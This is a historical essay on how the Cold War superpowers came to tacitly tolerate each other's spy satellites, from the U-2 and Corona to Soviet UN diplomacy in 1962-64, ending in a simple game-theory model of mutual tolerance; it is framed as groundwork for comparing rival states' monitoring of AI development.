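# How the Cold War superpowers came to tolerate each other's spy satellites, and whether rivals could tolerate monitoring of AI development in the same way

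## Overflight, airspace and the first spy satellites

A reconnaissance satellite photographs foreign territory or intercepts signals from orbit to gather intelligence. The United States first operated one successfully in 1960, and the Soviet Union did so in 1962. Moscow at first condemned the American satellites as espionage, but by 1972 it had signed two arms control agreements in which both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. For most of the years in between, neither government publicly admitted operating any. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar problem, because rival states have reasons both to watch each other's progress from outside and to resent being watched. How far the satellite case applies to AI depends on how the tolerance came about. That history starts with aircraft, at a time when the United States knew very little about the Soviet Union,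 the country it most feared.

### A closed country

American intelligence had estimated that the first Soviet atomic bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but in September 1949 an American weather aircraft on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris from a Soviet test. *The Spy Race* (Cuellar, 2022) reports that the West also lacked reliable maps of the country. Many dated from before the Russian revolution or from German preparations for the 1941 invasion, so the positions of cities, railways, bases and factories were often wrong or unknown.

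The memory of Pearl Harbor made this frightening. Terrill (1999), a historian of Air Force space law, traces much of President Dwight Eisenhower's space policy to his resolve that a nuclear version of that attack would never catch the United States unprepared. Eisenhower raised the problem with his scientific advisers in March 1954. In May 1960 he was still arguing to the press that a large attack could be prepared in secret in the Soviet Union, though not in most of the world.

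Soviet leaders also remembered a surprise attack. German aircraft made nearly 500 flights over Soviet territory before the invasion of June 1941, by Cuellar's count, and the Luftwaffe's opening strikes then devastated the Soviet air force. Foreign aerial photography was espionage, and in 1941 it had also preceded bombing. The Soviets had grounds for suspicion, since Terrill notes that in the early 1950s the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, wanted better reconnaissance to pick targets behind the Iron Curtain. A photograph that can be used to reassure a president that no attack is coming can also be used to direct a bomber crew to an airfield. Moscow said it refused Open Skies, Eisenhower's 1955 offer of mutual aerial inspection, because the flights would be used to gather targets, though it also had weaknesses to hide.

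### Sovereignty without a ceiling

The law on aircraft favoured Moscow. Under Article 1 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory". Article 3 forbids military, customs and police aircraft to fly over another state without its authorization, and Article 8 applies the same condition to pilotless aircraft. Overflight, meaning passage over another state's territory by aircraft or satellite, was therefore unlawful for aircraft unless the state below agreed. The Soviet Union did not join the convention until 1970, but Sislin and Caddell (2017), in *From U-2 to CORONA*, attribute the delay to politics. Moscow took the rule seriously from the beginning and often complained when others broke it.

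Nobody had settled where airspace ended. The delegates at Chicago in 1944, like those who drew up the Paris convention of 1919, did not discuss outer space or set a height at which a state's sovereignty stopped. John Cobb Cooper, a law professor who had served in the American delegation at Chicago, raised the question in a 1951 article. Sislin and Caddell cite a later review that found lawyers had proposed boundaries anywhere from 12 miles up to infinity. Some used the greatest height at which a wing gives lift, some the lowest height at which a satellite can complete an orbit, and others a different measure. Another group of lawyers thought it was a mistake to look for a boundary at all. *Artificial Satellites*, an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports Wilfred Jenks's view that projecting a country's borders upward into space contradicts the basic facts of astronomy.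 On that view, the nearest model for space was the high seas, which every country may use but none may own.

The gap first had practical consequences in the winter of 1955–56, when the US Air Force released 516 balloons with automatic cameras to drift across the Soviet Union on the prevailing winds. The Americans recovered 46 of the camera packages, 34 of which had worked. After Moscow protested, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed on 7 February 1956 to stop the launches, but he maintained that "the ownership of upper air" was "a disputable question under international law". Some of the press attacked this position, citing the Chicago Convention. Terrill thinks these critics were right about balloons, which float in air by any definition. But they also claimed that sovereignty extended upward without limit, which no treaty, custom or practice supported.

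### The U-2

Around 170 American airmen died on reconnaissance flights along and across the borders of the Soviet bloc and China between 1946 and 1960, according to Cuellar. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force responded by flying higher. Lockheed's U-2 cruised at 65,000 to 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters and missiles, and its backers expected it to stay out of reach until about 1960. At that height, a little over 12 miles, the U-2 would have counted as a spacecraft under the lowest boundary that lawyers proposed between airspace and outer space. The cover story for the flights was that the aircraft was studying the weather.

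The first U-2 crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. The planners had hoped that Soviet radar would not detect it, but radar operators tracked it from the start, and Moscow protested within a week. For almost four years the Soviet government knew about the flights but could not stop them. Eisenhower disliked the flights and suspended them from time to time, but he kept approving more because the photographs were useful. The photographs ended a scare in Washington over a supposed Soviet lead in heavy bombers, and in 1957 they showed the range at Tyuratam from which the Soviets launched their first intercontinental missile and the first satellite.

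On 1 May 1960 a Soviet surface-to-air missile brought down a U-2 that was attempting the first flight all the way across the Soviet Union. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, survived, and the Soviet authorities put the wreckage on display. A Soviet court sentenced Powers to ten years. Eisenhower stopped flights over the Soviet Union, which left the United States without its best source of pictures.

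### What Sputnik settled

Washington had been preparing an alternative since 1955. That February, a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported to Eisenhower on the danger of surprise attack. One of its proposals was to launch a satellite that would set a legal precedent for later military satellites to fly over other countries. Eisenhower approved such a policy in May. The first American satellite would be a scientific one, part of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. In 1956 Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, ordered that no American military satellite fly before the scientific one.

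The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit on 4 October 1957. It passed over most of the world's countries without their permission, and no government lodged a diplomatic protest. Four days later Quarles, by now Deputy Secretary of Defense, told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing the idea that space was free for all to cross. According to NASA's history of the period, Eisenhower next asked about a reconnaissance satellite. Quarles repeated the point on 10 October, and the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) record him listing freedom of outer space among the objectives of the American satellite programme. According to a summary by the Eisenhower Foundation, he also told the cabinet that Moscow would now find it harder to object to foreign satellites crossing Soviet territory.

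Some writers have wondered whether Eisenhower deliberately let the Soviets launch the first satellite. Terrill accepts that Quarles may have been content to come second if that led to free passage, but he calls it speculation to blame the American delay on the policy alone. American engineers had made their hydrogen warheads smaller, so their missiles needed less thrust. Soviet warheads were bulkier and required more powerful rockets, which were also better for reaching orbit.

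Sputnik was a narrower precedent than Quarles's remark suggests. It carried a radio transmitter and no camera, and it flew during a research year in which both powers had said in advance that they would launch satellites. The lack of protest showed that states would tolerate an object passing overhead, but did not show whether they would tolerate one that took pictures. Eisenhower asked at the October meeting about a newspaper story that Sputnik was photographing the United States, which Quarles doubted. The government's own conduct suggests that it still considered the question open. In June 1960 the Navy launched GRAB, a small satellite that listened for Soviet radars. Richelson (2007), in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, found that Eisenhower had to personally approve each use of it against Soviet radar, just as he had to approve each U-2 flight across Soviet territory.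 Officials feared that Moscow would go beyond protests and start to interfere with the satellites.

### Film from orbit

Work on a photographic satellite had by then been under way for two years. The Air Force's design, which would scan pictures on board and radio them down, was running late. The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) records that Killian and Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, proposed a simpler design to Eisenhower on 7 February 1958. Their satellite would carry ordinary film, circle the Earth three times and eject the film in a capsule. It would send out no radio signals that might give it away. Eisenhower approved the project the same day and gave the lead to the CIA, where Richard Bissell, who had run the U-2 program, took charge of it under the code name Corona.

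A Thor rocket with an Agena upper stage lifted Corona's camera to about 100 miles, where it photographed the Soviet Union as the satellite passed over. On the early flights, the film capsule came down after roughly a day, and an aircraft caught it in mid-air or a ship picked it up. The film then went to a laboratory and on to analysts in Washington, which could take several more days. Because of this delay, Corona could not warn of an attack already on its way. It was useful for photographing things that take months to build and do not move, such as missile sites, airfields and shipyards.

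The public heard of a research programme called Discoverer. Launches began in early 1959 and failed for more than a year and a half, until an Air Force plane caught a capsule containing film on 19 August 1960. Sislin and Caddell point out that the next day's *New York Times* reported both the recovery and Powers's sentence on its front page without connecting them.

That one flight, which lasted about a day, brought back more imagery of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had in four years, Richelson writes. It covered more than 1.65 million square miles, about a fifth of the country. That comparison measures only area, and U-2 photographs were much sharper. Early Corona pictures showed buildings, aircraft and submarines but left out much of the technical detail that analysts need to judge a weapon. But no missile then in service could shoot down a Corona, and it carried no pilot whom the Soviets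 could put on trial.

The National Reconnaissance Office, a secret agency that the Kennedy administration set up in 1961 to run the satellites, closed the gap in detail with a second type, Gambit. It first flew in 1963 and took pictures about as sharp as those from the U-2, but of a small number of places. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, Corona swept large areas to find targets, and Gambit then photographed selected ones closely enough for analysts to estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load. Hexagon, in service from 1971, was meant to combine Corona's coverage with Gambit's sharpness. It carried four film capsules and sent down about one a week, so a single satellite could keep taking pictures for about a month. Corona retired in May 1972. The delay in getting pictures shrank over the years but never disappeared, because all three types returned film.

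| Satellite | First success | What it was for | How the pictures came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corona (US) | August 1960 | Searching large areas | One film capsule, two by 1966 |
| Zenit (USSR) | April 1962 | General photography of foreign territory | Film and cameras together in one re-entry sphere |
| Gambit (US) | 1963 | Close detail of chosen sites | One film capsule, two by August 1969 |
| Hexagon (US) | 1971 | Large areas in detail | Four film capsules |

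The Soviet programme ran less than two years behind. Its satellite, Zenit, used a version of the spherical capsule that had carried Yuri Gagarin, with cameras in the cosmonaut's place. The whole sphere returned to Earth with the cameras and film inside. The first successful flight was in April 1962. Moscow announced it only as Cosmos 4, one of a numbered series of supposedly scientific satellites, a cover much like Discoverer's. From that spring, both sides were photographing each other's territory from orbit. According to Sislin and Caddell, each knew that the other was doing so, and each had come to expect that it would gain more from free use of orbit than it would lose by being photographed.

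This led to what can be called tacit acceptance, in which each side knowingly lets the other's monitoring continue and expects the same in return, without any stated agreement. The treaties of 1972 introduced the term national technical means (NTM) for a state's own technical systems for checking the other side's compliance without entering its territory. These are chiefly satellites, radars and listening posts.

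## How Soviet protest against spy satellites began and ended, 1960 to 1964

Before the United States had recovered any pictures from a satellite, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, told other leaders that he did not mind cameras in orbit. In mid-May 1960, two weeks after Powers's U-2 came down, he was at a summit in Paris with the American, British and French leaders, demanding an apology from Eisenhower. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, lost patience and said that Soviet satellites probably crossed France every day without his permission, and that nobody had told him what was in them. As Sislin and Caddell quote him, Khrushchev answered that he cared only about what flew over the Soviet Union "with a man in it". State Department officials later noted that he had also offered at Paris to let American satellites "take as many pictures as they want".

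The answer committed Khrushchev to very little. He needed a rule that condemned the U-2 but not Sputnik, so he distinguished between craft with and without a pilot. Two years later his diplomats asked the United Nations to condemn satellites that gathered intelligence, but by the end of 1963 they had stopped asking. Throughout this period, Khrushchev told foreigners in private that the satellites did not trouble him.

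### Private complaints

American officials expected a harsher reaction than the one in Paris. The State Department's *Probable Reactions to U.S. Reconnaissance Satellite Programs* (1960), an intelligence estimate from that August, assumed that the U-2 affair had shown Moscow how badly Washington wanted pictures. It also concluded, in Richelson's summary, that the Soviets would have to react if Washington admitted to the satellites.

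The Soviets first objected to satellite reconnaissance in private. *The National Reconnaissance Program*, an undated National Reconnaissance Office paper from 1968 or later, reports several approaches in 1961 and early 1962 but gives no names or exact dates. *The Partnership*, a history of the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight, describes talks on space cooperation in New York in March 1962 between Anatoly Blagonravov, a Soviet academician, and Hugh Dryden, the deputy head of NASA. At a later meeting in the Soviet mission, Blagonravov briefly mentioned spy satellites. Dryden thought the conversations were "generally free of cold-war propaganda". Blagonravov's remark was a mild protest from a government that had put Powers on trial and displayed the wreckage of his plane.

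Ignorance of the American programme is unlikely to explain why the Soviet response was mild. The Air Force had openly announced its Samos reconnaissance satellite, and the Kennedy administration began to cut back public information about it only in January 1961. In mid-1962 the CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* said there was "little doubt" that Moscow knew of the programme. According to the report, the Soviets were unsure only how well it worked, and could make a fair guess from what they knew of the U-2's camera.

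During 1962 the Soviet Union took its complaint into negotiations. According to the National Reconnaissance Office paper, the legitimacy of satellite reconnaissance became a precondition in talks on disarmament and the peaceful uses of space. On 26 May President Kennedy ordered a review to make sure that nothing his diplomats agreed to about space would restrict American spy satellites. Eleven days later the Soviet delegation at Geneva proposed a text that would have restricted them.

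### The clause of June 1962

The text was a draft declaration of basic principles for the use of outer space. In paragraph 8, the Soviet drafters declared that using satellites to collect intelligence in the territory of foreign states was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". According to Yuri Kolosov, a professor at the Russian foreign ministry's university, the delegation submitted the draft on 6 June 1962 to the legal sub-committee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which had 28 member states (Kolosov (1997), in *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, gives the document numbers). The delegation laid it before the full committee in New York on 10 September. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962) prints it in full.

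The Soviets objected to the purpose of the flight, wherever it took place, and did not claim that a satellite trespassed. Paragraph 2 of their own text made space free for all states to explore and use, and barred any state from claiming sovereignty over it. Moscow could hardly have argued otherwise, since in December 1961 it had joined a unanimous General Assembly in commending the same principle.

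Howard Taubenfeld, an American law professor, set out both sides' arguments at a seminar in the spring of 1963, and an extract appeared as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* (1963). The Soviets argued that espionage, whether on the ground or from orbit, interferes in a state's internal affairs and is therefore unlawful under general international law and the UN Charter. The United States held that a state may look at whatever it can see from a place that belongs to nobody, as ships do from the high seas. It added that a free society facing a closed one had a right to know of preparations for war. The Soviets replied that they would never start a war, so a system for detecting a Soviet attack must really be meant for preparing an American one. Taubenfeld thought the law supported neither side, because states had not yet made law on the question. He also saw no objective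 way to prove that someone was collecting information only to keep the peace, since the same information would be useful in a war.

Paragraph 8 was also milder than paragraph 5 of the same draft. The drafters wrote in paragraph 5 that the use of space for war propaganda "shall be prohibited", but in paragraph 8 they only called intelligence satellites incompatible with mankind's objectives. The difference may be only stylistic, but paragraph 8 condemned the practice without obliging anyone to stop.

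In March 1962 the committee's members had agreed to make decisions without voting, so one determined delegation could hold up any text. This allowed the United States to block paragraph 8, but it also allowed the Soviet Union to block everything the Americans wanted. In September the committee reported to the General Assembly that it had not agreed on any of the legal proposals before it.

The Assembly itself did vote, and the Americans were less sure of themselves there. The CIA draft expressed doubt that they could win wide support for a right to conduct reconnaissance from space. Some countries outside the Soviet bloc had joined it in suggesting that a state need not return a spy satellite that landed on its soil. The draft advised against forcing the question in any world forum unless Washington could count on a majority. These fears suggest what Moscow might have tried if winning had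 been its main aim.

### What Khrushchev was saying meanwhile

In July 1962, a few weeks after the clause first appeared, Khrushchev told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that he had seen photographs from Soviet satellites. Soviet delegates had just condemned satellite reconnaissance, but the Soviet Union's own Zenit had first flown successfully that April. Khrushchev said the photographs showed airfields, factories and even parked aircraft, but not what the aircraft were for or what the factories made, and that it was "always possible to conceal essential information".

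Khrushchev was franker a year later. In July 1963 he told Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian statesman, that it was possible to photograph the whole United States from any angle and that he assumed the Americans were doing the same to the Soviet Union. In May 1964 he warned Drew Pearson, an American journalist, that the two countries would clash if American aircraft kept flying over Cuba. He said satellites could supply the information instead, and that he would be "delighted" to exchange photographs with President Johnson.

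Sislin and Caddell found these remarks in a secret memorandum that State Department officials compiled in 1964. The remarks are better evidence of what Khrushchev wanted Washington to hear than of what he believed. He must have known that his listeners would pass them on, and some plainly served his interests. In 1962 it suited him to suggest that cameras missed what mattered, and in 1964 he wanted the U-2s away from Cuba.

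Khrushchev's private remarks are still consistent, from before the UN clause to after it. If he had accepted satellites only in 1963, those remarks should have changed that year. They became more detailed, but he was not noticeably more tolerant in 1964 than he had been at Paris, although his government did change what it asked other states to sign.

### How the clause disappeared

Moscow tried again on 16 April 1963, when the legal sub-committee began a new session in New York. Nikolai Fedorenko, the chief Soviet delegate, told reporters that he was tabling a new draft with 11 main points. These still included the point about intelligence satellites, according to *Russia Proposes World Space Pact* (1963), a Reuters story in New Zealand's *The Press*. Fedorenko also said that the Soviet and American delegations had begun talks on space law.

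The clause had moved from paragraph 8 to paragraph 9, and the Soviets now supported it with a second clause. Colonel F. Ned Hand, an Air Force lawyer who represented the Defense Department in the American delegation, traced the wording for his superiors two years later (Hand (1965), in *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee*). In 1962 the Soviet draft had promised the return of all satellites and capsules found outside the launching state. In April and May 1963 the sub-committee considered a separate Soviet draft agreement on rescue and return, which proposed that nobody should return a spacecraft carrying devices for gathering intelligence. Corona dropped its film in capsules, so the United States had a practical as well as a legal reason to dislike that exception.

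The Soviet position showed signs of shifting in the summer. In June the American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, drew attention to six Soviet launches that Moscow had not registered there. The Soviet reply was hostile, but milder on some points than earlier propaganda, and Moscow did not ask the UN to circulate it. Fedorenko reportedly called himself "eager for consultations" with the Americans on legal matters. These details come from *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions* (Cleveland and Meeker, 1963), a memorandum from two State Department officials to Secretary of State Dean Rusk. The officials thought the nuclear test ban talks in Moscow and the open breach between the Soviet Union and China had improved the chances of agreement, though they warned that Soviet policy might not have changed at all. Rusk approved a direct approach to the Soviets before the full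 committee met in September.

The General Assembly unanimously adopted its declaration of legal principles for outer space on 13 December 1963, as resolution number 1962. It included parts of the paper the Americans had prepared for the Soviets and, according to Kolosov, most of the Soviet draft. He lists three Soviet proposals that were left out: the ban on war propaganda, the rule that only states could operate in space, and the clause on reconnaissance. He says none of the three ever entered a UN instrument on space, but the declaration itself contains weaker versions of the first two. Its preamble applies an earlier UN condemnation of war propaganda to outer space, and paragraph 5 lets private bodies operate there only if a state authorizes and supervises them. The Soviets got no such substitute for the reconnaissance clause.

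It is unclear when Moscow gave way. Kolosov lists the drafts of June 1962 and April 1963, then moves directly to the declaration. Sislin and Caddell write that the Soviet ambassador was still seeking a ban in September 1963. By their account, he amended the Soviet draft to "fix the prohibition" of satellites that gather intelligence, and at another meeting he spoke of recording their "impermissibility". The amendment is odd because the April draft already dealt with the subject. He may have been restoring a clause dropped from an intervening version, replacing the milder "incompatible" with an outright ban, or repeating the Soviet position for the record while others negotiated it away.

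If the September report is right, Moscow dropped the demand within about three months of it. Hand calls the declaration a compromise in which the Soviet bloc gave up its wording, and the State Department's editors record that the final text includes parts of the American paper. Neither Hand nor the editors say when the Soviet bloc made the concession.

The Soviet bloc kept making the argument after it dropped the wording. Hand found its delegates relying on general phrases in the new declaration, which required states to use space for the benefit of mankind and in accordance with international law. In March 1964 the Soviets proposed that states should return only spacecraft launched for peaceful exploration, and Hungary proposed a heavier liability for damage caused during an "unlawful activity". By October 1964 the Soviet draft covered only craft launched "in accordance with" the declaration.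 Hand thought this was a trap, because by signing, the United States would have conceded that some launches fell outside the declaration, and he knew the bloc meant spy satellites. But refusing to sign looked like an admission of guilt, and Hand complained that it left the United States "in the posture of being against discouraging sin".

At the March 1964 meeting in Geneva, the two powers also took the same side when India and other neutral states sought to limit space to non-military uses. The Soviet and American delegates answered together that questions of illegal use belonged in the disarmament talks, although the Soviet bloc's delegates made clear that they still opposed espionage from space. In October 1965, more than three years after the clause first appeared, Hand still feared that Moscow might yet gather a UN majority against observation satellites, though he admitted that this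 was a hunch and that he did not know the views of more senior officials.

### Why Moscow let it go

The concession has several possible explanations, most of which are compatible with one another. The dates help separate what made it possible from what could have brought it about in late 1963.

The Sputnik precedent came too early to explain when Moscow dropped its complaint. Soviet drafters had clearly taken it into account by June 1962, because they conceded free passage and objected to espionage instead. The precedent explains the form of the complaint, but not why Moscow would drop it after its lawyers had already adapted it to the precedent.

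The Soviets' inability to shoot down satellites has a similar flaw as an explanation for their retreat. American officials believed in mid-1962 that Moscow was developing an anti-satellite weapon and might have some capability by 1963, but the Soviets did not test one until later in the decade. A state that cannot shoot down a satellite has more reason to seek a law against it. Moscow had acted similarly over the U-2, protesting the flights until it had a missile that could reach the plane. This inability may explain why the Soviets went to the UN, and it explains why they did not attack the satellites. It could explain the retreat only if Soviet leaders had decided that a protest they could not enforce made them look weak, and neither Khrushchev's remarks nor the UN drafts contain any sign of this reasoning.

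The clause appeared two months after Zenit's first success, so Moscow began its formal campaign against spy satellites when it was already using them. This counts against the simple form of the most natural explanation, that the Soviet Union stopped protesting because it had spy satellites of its own. The clause also posed little threat to Zenit, because a government that never admits to spying from orbit can condemn the practice and carry on with it.

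A weaker form of the explanation holds up better. The more Moscow relied on its satellites, the less it would want other states to treat a UN text as grounds for interfering with them. The Soviet Union had one good flight in April 1962 but not yet a dependable service. By July 1963, Khrushchev was boasting to Spaak about photographing the whole United States. In his own abstract of *Soviet Outer Space Policy*, Thomas Hughes, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, described a Soviet government that moved slowly on space agreements and took care not to shut itself out of possible military advantages. An enforced ban on satellite intelligence would have shut it out of one.

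Before that summer, Washington had not been certain that Soviet satellites took photographs, despite what Khrushchev had told Thompson. On 3 July 1963 John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, told Rusk by telephone that the United States had been trying for some time to find out, and that the CIA now had "good reproductions" of the Soviet pictures. *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images* (Aftergood 2015) describes the remark as puzzling, because it implies a capability that historians had not known about. If McCone was right, both governments could be confident from about then that each was photographing the other. The timing fits the Soviet retreat, but McCone's remark is evidence about what the Americans knew, and the decision to retreat was made in Moscow.

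China's role is harder to assess. The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing became fully public in July 1963, which fits the timing, and a Soviet government worried about a hostile neighbour would have wanted pictures of it. Read literally, the clause would have condemned those pictures too. But Cleveland and Meeker cited the quarrel as a sign that Moscow might want better relations with Washington in general. Khrushchev did not mention China in any of the four remarks that the State Department collected. He may plausibly have wanted to watch China from orbit, but for now that idea rests on what a sensible Soviet leader would have wanted.

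Soviet leaders may also have learned that they could live with being seen. In 1960 the secret they most needed to keep was how few long-range missiles they had. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead and knew it. After that, more photographs could do only limited harm, and months passed without an attack. But this explanation is hard to test, because the learning could have happened at any time and would fit almost any sequence of events. The two events that should have mattered most did not change the Soviet diplomats' position. They introduced the clause eight months after Gilpatric's speech and brought it back in April 1963, six months after American aerial photographs had exposed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev's remark to Thompson also suggests another explanation. He was saying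 that the essentials could still be hidden, which is a reason to tolerate cameras without accepting exposure.

Bargaining fits the timing best, if the bargain was about space law. The partial test ban, which the two powers and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, probably helped by improving relations. But Moscow can hardly have given up paragraph 8 in return for the test ban if its ambassador was still pressing for a ban on spy satellites in September. The committee worked by agreement without votes, and Kennedy's officials had made it policy in 1962 to accept no agreement that restricted the satellites. Moscow therefore could not get American support for a declaration on space that included paragraph 8. The Soviets gave up a condemnation that was never going to pass and obtained a unanimous declaration that contained most of their own text.

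Moscow did not have to approve of reconnaissance in return, and it did not. Hughes wrote in 1964 that the Soviets might share the American goal of making the satellites legitimate, but had not conceded the point in public and might be holding it back as a "bargaining counter". This fits what Hand saw in the sub-committee, where the bloc had stopped asking for a ban but would not admit that no ban existed. The Soviets' experience with their own cameras, and perhaps a growing indifference to American ones, would have left them little to lose by dropping the demand, and the chance of a declaration gave them an occasion to do so. This explanation is an inference from the order of events, and the minutes of a Soviet meeting could overturn it.

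### Steinberg, Garthoff and Gaddis

The best-known American accounts emphasize different parts of this story. Gerald Steinberg's *Satellite Reconnaissance: The Role of Informal Bargaining* (1983) argues that the two governments bargained without formal talks or a written agreement. Each acted, watched how the other responded, and inferred from hints and silences what the other would tolerate. Khrushchev's asides to foreigners fit this explanation, as does a UN campaign that Moscow kept up for more than a year without forcing a showdown. But an observer can read almost any silence as a signal in hindsight, and an unspoken offer is hard to tell from indifference.

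As a State Department official, Raymond Garthoff concurred in Cleveland and Meeker's memorandum of July 1963. His *Banning the Bomb in Outer Space* (1980–81) describes a related negotiation, which led to a General Assembly resolution of October 1963 against putting nuclear weapons into orbit. Washington had worried a year earlier that such a ban could endanger reconnaissance, because checking that a satellite carried no bomb might require an inspection that would also reveal a camera. The 1962 draft report from the CIA's files shows that the agencies disagreed about this. The Defense Department and the CIA opposed proposing a ban because of the risk to the reconnaissance programme, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the risk manageable. The Assembly eventually adopted the resolution with no provision for inspection. For Garthoff, as a government insider, the spy satellites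 were something American negotiators had to protect while they bargained over other things.

In *The Long Peace* (1987), the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis called the result of this process a "reconnaissance satellite regime" and counted it among the things that kept relations between the superpowers stable. Political scientists use "regime" to mean a set of expectations that states observe whether or not they have written them down. The title of his chapter on it, "Learning to Live with Transparency", describes the whole period up to the treaties of 1972 well. It fits less well in the autumn of 1963, when the Soviets withdrew a sentence from a draft but went on objecting to espionage from space.

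All three wrote before Washington declassified Corona in 1995 and had to infer Soviet reasons mainly from American evidence and public Soviet statements. Kolosov, writing in Moscow in 1997, listed the proposals that the Soviets had failed to get into the declaration but did not say why they had dropped this one.

Without the Soviet files, outsiders cannot tell who decided to drop the clause, or whether the leadership had to make that decision. The foreign ministry lawyers who wrote paragraph 8 may not have known that Zenit had just flown, in which case their draft contradicted Khrushchev's conversation with Thompson because of secrecy rather than strategy. The Soviet military may have asked for the protest, or may have asked for it to stop. Perhaps nobody in Moscow expected the clause to pass, and the drafters included it so they would have something to concede.

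On 17 June 1964, representatives of the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA and other agencies discussed a proposal to talk to Khrushchev about the success of American spy satellites. Richelson records that they set it aside. Khrushchev lost power that October.

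## What tacit acceptance meant and why it depended on official silence

Khrushchev's successors did not repeat his remarks about satellites, even informally. By the spring of 1966 the Soviet Union had a large reconnaissance programme in operation. Its diplomats still called the American programme illegal espionage, but they no longer pressed the case against it at the United Nations. *Political Aspects of Disclosure of Space Reconnaissance Capabilities* (1966), a State Department draft for other agencies, said that Moscow had muted its challenge but had not retracted it. It also said that the department's task had changed from winning acceptance for an unfamiliar idea, as in 1962, to preserving "the present wide tacit acceptance" of it.

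### What counts as tacit acceptance

Tacit acceptance requires each side to know that the other is watching it, to leave the other's satellites alone, and to expect the same in return. Satellites also keep flying in several other situations, so those situations look like tacit acceptance from outside.

A state that consents to foreign airliners crossing its territory can attach conditions or withdraw its permission. Washington never asked Moscow for permission to fly reconnaissance satellites over the Soviet Union, and Moscow never gave it.

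Legal recognition would have meant admitting that the other side had a right to watch. As late as mid-1966, a Soviet delegate to the UN said in private that his government could not accept reconnaissance as a peaceful use of space. American officials took care not to weaken their own claim to that right. In the National Reconnaissance Office's *Satellite Contingency Planning* (1971), a staff officer warned that a defensive reaction to apparent Soviet interference with a satellite might suggest "that we might not have a full and legal right" to cross Soviet borders through space.

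The Soviets were not indifferent to being photographed either, since they tried to hide from the satellites. In an August 1972 memorandum quoted in The Space Review, Lew Allen, the general who ran the National Reconnaissance Office's West Coast branch, wrote that the Soviets were increasingly using techniques to avoid detection by satellite.

It is harder to rule out that Moscow tolerated the satellites only because it had no choice, as with the U-2 before 1960. The Soviet Union could not shoot down satellites for most of the 1960s and began testing an anti-satellite weapon in orbit only in 1968, so leaving them alone before then proved little. But Soviet diplomats could have protested all along, and by 1966 they had largely stopped doing so at the UN. This is the earliest good evidence of Soviet restraint.

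By this definition, State Department officials used the phrase loosely when they applied it to the whole world, because most countries had no satellites and could expect nothing in return for tolerating other people's. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Assessment of the Confrontation Risk*, an undated draft from the late 1960s, comes closer to the definition when it describes "an unspoken status quo arrangement" between the two powers. Neither publicly admitted to having a spy satellite programme, and neither wanted, "at least at present", to disturb the other's.

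### How rivals settle a limit without discussing it

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how adversaries can reach such an arrangement without negotiating, through a process he called tacit bargaining. Each side acts in ways the other can observe, and both look for a stopping place that each expects the other to recognize. Schelling's example was poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides could understand a limit of no gas at all, but allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which they could not have settled without talking.

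Not interfering with satellites in orbit is a simple limit. A rule that allowed photographs only up to a certain sharpness would not have worked, because neither side could tell what the other's camera had recorded. Each could see the other's launches, orbits and returning capsules, and how it behaved at the United Nations. By the late 1960s both powers opposed drawing a legal boundary between airspace and outer space, while France, with support from Egypt and Belgium, wanted one. Officials at the National Reconnaissance Office noticed that the two powers agreed, and feared that a boundary would lead to UN regulation of what satellites did. Without mentioning reconnaissance, each power could show the other that it too preferred to leave the boundary undefined.

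Observers can also misread conduct. Around the beginning of 1971, the French press reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The National Reconnaissance Office had no sign that anything had happened to its satellites. The Space Review suggests the story grew out of Soviet anti-satellite tests in October 1970 and an American rocket failure that November, which left a missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit. A government that mistook such a failure for an attack might retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

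### When tolerance can hold

A simple repeated game shows when two states would keep to such an arrangement without a treaty. In each round, each state either tolerates the other's satellites or interferes with them. Let *b* be the value of seeing the rival, *c* the loss from being seen, and *k* the loss from interfering, including the diplomatic blame. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round relative to the present one.

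If both states tolerate each other's satellites, each receives *b* − *c*. A state that interferes while the other tolerates receives *b* − *k*, because it can still observe the other but is no longer observed. If both interfere, neither can observe the other and each receives −*k*. When *c* is smaller than *k*, a state loses more than it gains by interfering, so neither does. When *c* is larger than *k*, a state that cares only about the present round will interfere.

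Suppose that each state would answer any interference by interfering in every later round. A state that tolerates for good then receives *b* − *c* in each round, which adds up to (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*). A state that interferes receives *b* − *k* once and −*k* in every round after that, which adds up to *b* − *k*/(1 − *d*). Tolerance is at least as good when

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *b* − *k*/(1 − *d*).

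Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and cancelling *b* leaves

*d* ≥ (*c* − *k*)/*b*.

The formula follows because a state that interferes gains *c* − *k* in every round from now on, but loses its view of the rival, worth *b*, in every round from the next one on. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They represent an open country that learns a great deal from satellites and a closed one that learns less and has more to hide.

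| | Open country | Closed country |
|---|---|---|
| Value of seeing, *b* | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of being seen, *c* | 3 | 4.5 |
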